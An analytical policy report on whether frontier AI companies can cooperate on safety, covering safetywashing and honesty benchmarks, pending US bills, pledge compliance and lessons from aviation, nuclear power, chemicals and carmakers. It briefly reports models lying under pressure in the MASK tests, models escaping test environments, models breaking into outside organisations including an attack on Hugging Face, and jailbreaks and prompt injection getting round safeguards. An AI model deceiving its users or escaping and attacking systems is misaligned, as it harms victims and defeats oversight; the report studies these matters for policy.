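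The sceptics' best evidence is a decision Anthropic made in the month of Amodei's essay. Fladgate reports that the company chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Leading developers, including Anthropic, had mostly given the institute such access for two years. Anthropic did not need an antitrust waiver or a promise from any rival to continue. It may have had a good reason, but dropping a check it had already accepted makes its call for outside scrutiny of the whole industry look less sincere.

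Huang has also accused the people warning about AI of acting irresponsibly. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* describes him as hinting at a coordinated campaign. The only evidence he seems to have offered is that the warnings came close together, but they also followed a summer of accidents. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. He dismisses estimates of a 10% risk as unscientific, but no measurement supports his figure of zero either.

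### What the objectors have agreed to

Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September, and Cohere signed the Paris call in November. These signatures and the companies' public statements give some idea of what each will accept.

| Company | What its chief executive opposes | What he accepts | What the company signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | An industry-wide slowdown and fixed delays before release | Outside evaluators, early government access and safety criteria approved by Meta's own board | White House Accord |
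| Nvidia | A slowdown, general AI rules, and relief from antitrust or liability law | Existing law, outside auditors and rules for particular products, such as self-driving cars | White House Accord |
| Cohere | Safety rules written by the leading American labs | Rules led by governments, in consultation with industry | Paris call |

Meta gave up very little by signing the Accord, which asks for a board review and an external auditor. Zuckerberg had already announced in August that his independent directors would approve Meta's safety criteria and check each release against them, and in September he praised outside evaluators. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang had also backed auditors before he signed. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that either man changed his mind.

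Cohere has been consistent too. It joined the voluntary commitments that the White House collected from AI companies in 2023. In June 2026 Gomez said that the political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards and regulation. In September he called for a globally coordinated response led by governments and the public (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere also signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gomez seems willing to follow the same rules as the leading labs as long as those labs do not control the rules.

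None of the three companies has agreed to let a competitor, or a body that competitors run, delay its models. Meta may be the most open to persuasion, because Zuckerberg wrote that "an industry-wide version" of its board process would be helpful. He may have meant that each company's directors should approve its own criteria, in which case the Accord already gives him most of what he wants. But if he meant that all companies should meet the same criteria, he is closer to Hassabis than his public opposition suggests.

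## Whether safety can be kept apart from what companies compete on

Zuckerberg's argument that people won't use misaligned agents creates a problem for proposals that rivals cooperate on safety. If customers choose a model partly because it is safe, then safety is part of the product, and a company that shares its safety methods gives away an advantage. Most of these proposals assume that companies can work together on safety while competing on everything else.

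Nuclear rivals once managed to keep safety apart from what they competed on. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. But a permissive action link is essentially a lock on a bomb, while many AI safety methods change the model itself, so they are harder to share without sharing something else of value.

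### Safety methods that improve the product

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People repeatedly pick the better of two answers from a model. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to get AI systems to do what people want.

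The method also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. A company that shared a better version of the method with its rivals would help them build models that were more popular as well as safer.

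Safety testing can have a similar effect. To find out the worst a model can do, testers look for ways to get its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps in such tests. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this instruction also greatly improved performance on many ordinary tasks, and that some developers now build it into their reasoning models.

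Companies will do safety work on their own when it improves their products, because it is profitable, but they have little reason to share it. They lose less by sharing safety work that does nothing for their products, but each company also has less reason to fund it. Joint funding therefore makes the most sense for safety work with little commercial value.

### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, the weighted sum that varied most from model to model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.

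They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on various safety benchmarks, each a standard test of one aspect of safety, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. On every benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings were the same, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark tested | Correlation with capability |
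|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Winning public votes between two models' answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
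| Not repeating back the answer a user wants (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the maths sections of the two main American university entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They warned that this allowed "safetywashing", in which developers present gains in capability as progress on safety.

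The choice of formula can hide the overlap. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and lower scores are better. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers the model gets right. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Confidence matches accuracy exactly in both models, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, only because the first is right more often. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that used only the gap.

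The bottom half of the table is encouraging for cooperation. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so a company could probably help its rivals prevent them without making their models more capable. The weapons result is a reason for caution, because more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A company that shared a method for raising capability would probably help spread that knowledge too.

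However, the study compared benchmarks rather than the methods that companies share. A method that improves jailbreak resistance could still be commercially valuable, for example if it also reduced needless refusals.

### What later research found

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge. They gave a model a task that pressured it to say something false, and asked it neutral questions to establish what it took to be true. They counted a statement as a lie only when it contradicted the model's neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). TruthfulQA, which many developers had used to test honesty, mainly measured accuracy.

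*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions in simulated tasks, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reported preliminary signs from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

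The latest of these studies, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such patterns depend heavily on which models researchers include. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 across 40 models. The correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both changes could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

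Researchers also disagree about which tests measure safety. The 2024 study examined Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment, but *PropensityBench* used the same ratings as its measure of capability. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, counted as a safety benchmark in 2024 because its creators designed it for research on supervising AI, but Wang and colleagues used it as half of their capability score.

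On the whole, the later work suggests that safe behaviour does not follow automatically from capability, so companies can work on it separately, at least in part. But a safety method that correlates only weakly with capability can still be valuable to a competitor, because customers may want an honest model as well as a capable one.

### What safety findings reveal

A company that explains why its model is safe may also have to explain how it built the model. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish checking a claim from finding out something new. For example, an inspector could confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset without trying to discover everything else about the training. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance roughly how much the other could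 see.

Bucknall and colleagues, writing about rival states, consider checking claims and writing common protocols the least risky areas for them to work on together. Evaluations and shared infrastructure are riskier. A good test of a dangerous ability, for instance, gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress. Rival states worry mainly about national security, but a company has similar reasons to worry about what a competitor might learn.

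Companies have already shown some of this caution. In the 2025 cross-testing exercise, Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. That reasoning could have been useful for copying the models. Incident reports can also reveal a company's plans. When OpenAI explained its part in the attack on Hugging Face, its competitors learned that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

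### Safety as a selling point

Companies differ enough on safety to compete on it. In the MASK tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. Britain's AI Security Institute concluded in December 2025, after two years of testing, that the protection safeguards gave also varied from company to company, although it got round them in every system it tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

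It is less clear that customers choose models for this reason. Felstead accepts that companies may have some profit motive to make AI safe, if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation, but he expects competition to weaken that motive. It is probably strongest where the customer would be the victim. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to care about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message for the agent to follow. In one test, GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of attacks and Llama-3.3-70B only 31%, counting only valid responses. A seller could advertise that difference, and would lose some of its advantage by telling the other company how to close the gap.

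The same business gains much less from a model that refuses to help terrorists make a virus. The business may even prefer a less cautious model if the cautious one also refuses legitimate questions about biology. Companies therefore give up less by sharing this kind of safety work, even though it matters more to the public.

When safety does help to sell models, companies also have a reason to choose flattering tests, and many tests are available. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models on a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but it came last at recognising that harmless records of other agents' work were harmless. The first benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, which ignores how serious each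 failure is.

*Safetywashing* claims that companies often report such scores for public relations. Its main example is Google DeepMind's use of a bias benchmark that had a 76.8% correlation with capability. This shows that a developer chose a poor measure of safety, but the study did not test why it did so or how often this happens. Common tests would make it harder for companies to pick their own, so a company with a strong safety record might benefit from such tests even if it had to share some of its methods.

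### What each kind of information gives away

The table below rates six kinds of information that companies might share. E marks a rating supported by a test result or a real event, and J marks a judgement.

| Information | Value to a rival's safety | Value to a rival's product | Could sharing do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack signatures (patterns that identify an attacker) | High, if the same attacker targets several companies (J) | Low (J) | Some. A leak would tell attackers what to change (J) |
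| Jailbreaks | High. Testers have got round every system they examined (E) | Low. Jailbreak resistance has no consistent link with capability (E) | High until companies fix the flaw, because a jailbreak is a working attack (J) |
| Evaluation methods | High. The 2025 exercise exposed flaws in both companies' tests (E) | Usually low (J), but high for some elicitation techniques (E) | Low for most tests, but high for some biological and cyber tests (J) |
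| Incident reports | High. Models from at least four companies have escaped their test environments (E) | Usually low (J), though one report revealed an unreleased model (E) | Some, if a report describes a weakness that nobody has fixed (J) |
| Training methods | High, if the method works on other companies' models (J) | High for human feedback (E), but lower for narrow methods such as removing knowledge of weapons (J) | Some. More capable models know more about weapons (E) |
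| Internal capability forecasts | Moderate. Rivals could prepare safeguards earlier (J) | High. Forecasts reveal plans and timetables (J) | Some. A rival that learns it is close behind may take more risks (J) |

Evidence that a problem is common does not prove that sharing would solve it. The high rating for jailbreaks, for example, is based on the assumption that a company can use a rival's discovery to protect its own model. This seems likely when the same attack works on both models, but less likely when the attack depends on a quirk of one. The ratings for attack signatures and forecasts are the least certain, because they rest entirely on judgement.

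Biology and cybersecurity need the most care. A test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus needs correct answers, which could help an attacker. Estimating how much damage an AI cyberattack could do may require detailed knowledge of the networks that run a country's power or water. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals focus on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content. They also cite early evidence that one party can run a test on another's model while keeping the test data private.

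A partner could also hide a flaw in a shared tool, such as a way to fake the results of software that checks compliance with an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. That would work for software, but companies would have to exchange a list of unfixed jailbreaks in private.

### Which safety work companies can share

Attack signatures, jailbreaks, most evaluation methods and the technical parts of incident reports can plausibly count as pre-competitive, because sharing them would help a rival with safety much more than with its product. Companies should still restrict access to the most dangerous details. Tools for checking claims about models probably count as pre-competitive too. Internal forecasts and most training methods do not, though narrow methods that remove a dangerous ability without changing the rest of the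 model could be an exception.

Most of the efforts that went ahead involved safety work that can be kept apart from what companies compete on. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but leaves out training methods and forecasts. The AI Safety Fund mainly pays for research on evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which were already on sale. The joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning asked developers to consider how their training methods affected monitoring, but not to reveal those methods.

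Proposals that would expose more of the product have made less progress. Under Musk's plan, companies would see their rivals' unreleased models, and OpenAI's proposed limits depend on figures it considers commercially sensitive. This pattern is consistent with companies cooperating where they give up little. But these proposals would also restrict companies more and carry more legal risk, so the threat to trade secrets may not be the main reason they have stalled.

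Some proposals have stalled even though they would have given away little of commercial value. The draft pact between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models but seems to have failed anyway. Companies are also still negotiating fuller incident sharing, although most reports would do little to improve a rival's product. But a report can embarrass the company that writes it or help someone sue it.

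## Whether voluntary agreements hold without a regulator

As long as incident reporting is voluntary, a company can hide an embarrassing accident. In November 2026 Amodei argued that only a law could make every developer follow safety rules. He warned that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

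In September, according to Stan, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought self-regulation was not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the industry to supervise itself. He points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company, Anthropic, was winning it.

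Chris Lehane of OpenAI is more optimistic about voluntary cooperation. He compared AI with aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But he also wants laws, and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. He and Amodei therefore disagree more about how much companies can achieve before they have a regulator than about whether AI needs one.

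The Trump administration prefers to let companies police themselves. It arranged the voluntary White House Accord, and in February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

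### The bills before Congress

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) surveys the many bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have proposed. The following bills bear most directly on whether companies keep their safety promises.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports | Introduced in July. Trahan is rewriting it |
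| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in July and sent to committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Warner (Democrat) | Create a government-led process for testing models | Outlined in July |
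| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims sue when AI agents hack them | Proposed |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) and the bill-tracking site BillTrack50:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deployed the model. It would also report critical safety incidents to the government.
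- Large developers would publish a plan for managing risk and hire independent auditors every year to check that they followed it. They would have to report catastrophic risks even from models they used only internally.
- The largest developers would also face continuing assessments by verification organisations that the government licenses.

Nobody has powers under the Accord comparable to those in the bill. A company that violated the bill's requirements could have to pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the penalty for defying a suspension order at up to $10 million, with possible criminal charges.

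Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft called for audits of large developers every six months. The bill is less strict in this respect, calling for one a year.

The act's sponsors disagree about state law. As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that it would override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits when AI helps to build its successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead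 without him.

Anthropic has also had trouble with the question of whether federal law should override state laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal. UA.News reports that in October someone leaked a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, partly on this point. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law. thezvi quotes the passage on liability with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

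The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, though Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

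Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). But none of these bills is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

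The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trahan might therefore find it easier to pass a stronger bill without Obernolte, but harder to make it law.

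Even a law passed next year would take time to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan for legislation OpenAI published in June gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the companies. Someone would still have to work out most of the latter. Companies will probably rely on voluntary arrangements for at least another year, so it matters how well they have kept their promises so far.

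### How well AI companies have kept their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023. The promises included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content and publishing what the models could and couldn't do. The researchers divided each promise into specific items and looked for public evidence that each company had done them.

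OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies that signed first generally did better than those that joined later. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. A company might reasonably keep quiet about its defences. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can check a promise than of whether a company kept it. But a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to spend money on keeping its own.

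The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a clearer test, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original 16 signatories. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve frameworks to assess and scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

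The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among them on each criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept, said clearly what level of capability would make them pause, or looked systematically for risks they had not thought of.

This test is stricter than the one the companies agreed to, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. The criticism about pausing is more serious, because it's hard to show that a company broke its promise to stop at a threshold if it never said exactly where the threshold is.

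Nobody has the authority to settle disputes about whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. In August, 60 British MPs accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. A regulator would have had to decide who was right, but without one the dispute ended unresolved.

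Later evidence is mixed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published new grades for eight AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*, and the best was a C+. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute isn't neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but outside experts did the grading.

Since then, Anthropic has dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals do, but both it and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in. According to thezvi, however, the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they offered, partly to protect their intellectual property.

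Evaluators who can only advise can't make a company act on their findings, even if they have full access. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The tools she listed were common measurements, ways to report a failed test to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

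The pledges had some effect. Most frontier developers had no published safety framework in early 2024, but most had one a year later. California then passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the pledges worked much better at getting companies to publish documents than at getting them to accept limits.

Laws can also create paperwork. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with the California law and kept its own policy alongside it.

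### Airlines

The airline industry, Lehane's example, has the best record of the four considered here. Its system for sharing warnings came about in large part because of a crash that a warning might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Google's undisclosed break-ins before the attack on Hugging Face were a similar missed chance to warn others.

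The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over running the system in 1976. NASA removes names and identifying details, and publishes what it learns. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents, if the person involved reports them within ten days. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

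Much of pilots' incentive to report near misses is protection from a regulator's penalty. An AI company that reported a near miss to SAFA, the planned standards body, would get no such protection, because SAFA would have no penalty to waive.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team dates from the late 1990s and includes airlines, aircraft makers, unions, NASA and the FAA. Its members study accidents together, estimate how many lives each possible fix would save and what it would cost, and agree to adopt the best ones. Their first goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it also credits new aircraft and new regulations.

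Airlines have good commercial reasons to take part, because a crash frightens passengers away from other airlines as well. They also know that the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule. One of the team's early priorities was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA made it mandatory, so an airline that refused to fit it would have lost the right to fly.

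Aviation's safety system sometimes fails even with a regulator. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. The FAA had also let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Aviation's record therefore strongly supports sharing safety information, but it does little to show that an industry can do without a regulator.

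### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 killed nobody, but it threatened the future of every nuclear plant in the US. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the plants had founded their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what to look for. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the report confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, describes how embarrassing this was for the executives whose plants had the worst grades.

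The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums. Federal law gives companies another reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because after a very costly accident, the owners of every reactor have to help pay the victims, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little in response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees thinks that INPO's influence depends on the NRC, because companies that ignore their peers know they will hear from the NRC next.

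Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't deserve all of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

INPO also had an easier job than an AI standards body would have. In the 1980s most of its members were regional monopolies, and state officials let them recover their costs from customers. A utility could stop its reactor for repairs without losing customers, whereas an AI company that paused to fix a problem could lose customers in weeks.

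But competition doesn't necessarily ruin such a scheme. After many states opened electricity to competition, some nuclear plants were sold to independent power companies. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these plants with ones that had not been sold, and found no sign that safety had got worse. Some measures had improved, likely in part because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, which made safe operation profitable. This incentive may be weaker for an AI company, which can keep selling its existing models while it investigates an accident with a new one.

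### Chemicals

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, is the closest match to a voluntary AI pledge, because for years it had no serious penalties. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical association adopted the programme in 1988 and required every member to sign up. Members promised to follow a long list of good practices on pollution, accidents and dealing with neighbours, and reported their own progress.

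*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced its members' pollution. Since the late 1980s, federal law had required factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members with other chemical companies up to 1996, weighting each chemical by how harmful it was and adjusting for each factory's size and type. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Companies with worse pollution were also more likely to have joined, perhaps because they most needed to improve their reputations.

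A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered more than 3,000 plants up to 2001 and found that joining the programme raised a company's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar non-members. But in a companion paper, the same economists found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds.

Companies may keep the promises that also protect themselves, which would explain the apparent contradiction. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies may likewise work hardest to prevent failures that would make them lose customers or secrets.

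Responsible Care may also have protected bad performers. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that the programme reduced this effect. Investors apparently trusted members more, although they were not polluting less. If the same thing happened in AI, a weak standards body would be worse than none, because it would reduce the pressure on careless companies without making them safer.

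In the mid-2000s the association began to require members to have outside auditors certify them. It had taken nearly twenty years.

### Carmakers

Joint work on safety can also hold a whole industry back. Los Angeles had a severe smog problem in the 1950s, and US carmakers agreed to cooperate on devices to clean exhaust fumes and to share their patents for free. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete. According to the government, no company would fit a new device until all of them were ready.

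California's experience supports the accusation. The carmakers had told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 California approved devices from four independent manufacturers, so new cars would soon have to carry one. The carmakers then found they could have their own ready for the 1966 models. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing and promised to stop the alleged conduct.

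Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that for more than five years they had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each company therefore knew that the others would not clean exhaust any better than the law required, though all had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement.

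A regulator did not prevent the problem in the European case, because the companies were already subject to a legal limit on emissions and did no more than it required. An AI standards body could have the same effect if its members came to see passing its tests as enough. That would weaken the competition on safety that Amodei calls a race to the top.

Outsiders exposed the delay in California by building something better. Independent evaluators and safety start-ups could expose similar delays in AI, but only if they had enough access to show what was possible.

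### Which of these conditions AI shares

The four industries suggest some reasons why members keep to a joint scheme. AI has a few of them, and only in part.

| Industry | Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Who can punish a member? | What can outsiders measure? | How stable is the membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Yes, because passengers stay away | The FAA | Crashes and deaths per flight | Fairly stable, because airlines need a licence |
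| US nuclear power | Yes, through public opinion and shared insurance costs | The NRC and the insurer | Emergency shutdowns, injuries and radiation doses | Very stable |
| US chemicals | Yes, but less after Responsible Care began | Nobody within the scheme until outside certification | Toxic emissions | Stable, but many companies never joined |
| Carmakers | Hardly, because pollution is gradual and harms the public | Competition authorities, years later | Emissions, but not technology that companies hold back | Stable |
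| Frontier AI | Partly | No federal regulator with power over the whole field | Very little so far | Unstable |

AI companies say that an accident at one would hurt them all, but investors have not yet acted as if they believe it. Anthropic had its record stock-market listing four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations. A much worse accident could change this, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but the right incentive would then come only after serious harm.

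AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some of their policies. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk has no reason to inspect the company that creates it. California can fine developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives voluntary promises some legal force there, but the original version of the FRONTIER Act would override the state's law.

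The voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power began when regulators could already ground an aircraft or close a plant. The FAA was almost twenty years old when NASA began collecting near-miss reports, and nuclear power had federal regulators long before it had INPO. SAFA would have to persuade companies to obey it before any such regulator existed, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that persuasion alone would achieve little.

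Measurement is perhaps the easiest gap to close. Airlines can count deaths per million flights, but no AI company publishes a comparable rate. Anthropic came close in July, when it reported three break-ins in 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Its rivals do not appear to have published equivalent figures, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's rate is good or bad. A company that looked harder would also find more incidents, and so seem more dangerous than one that had not looked. NASA avoids that problem by keeping the people who report incidents anonymous, but the source of a report would be much harder to disguise among only five or six frontier developers.

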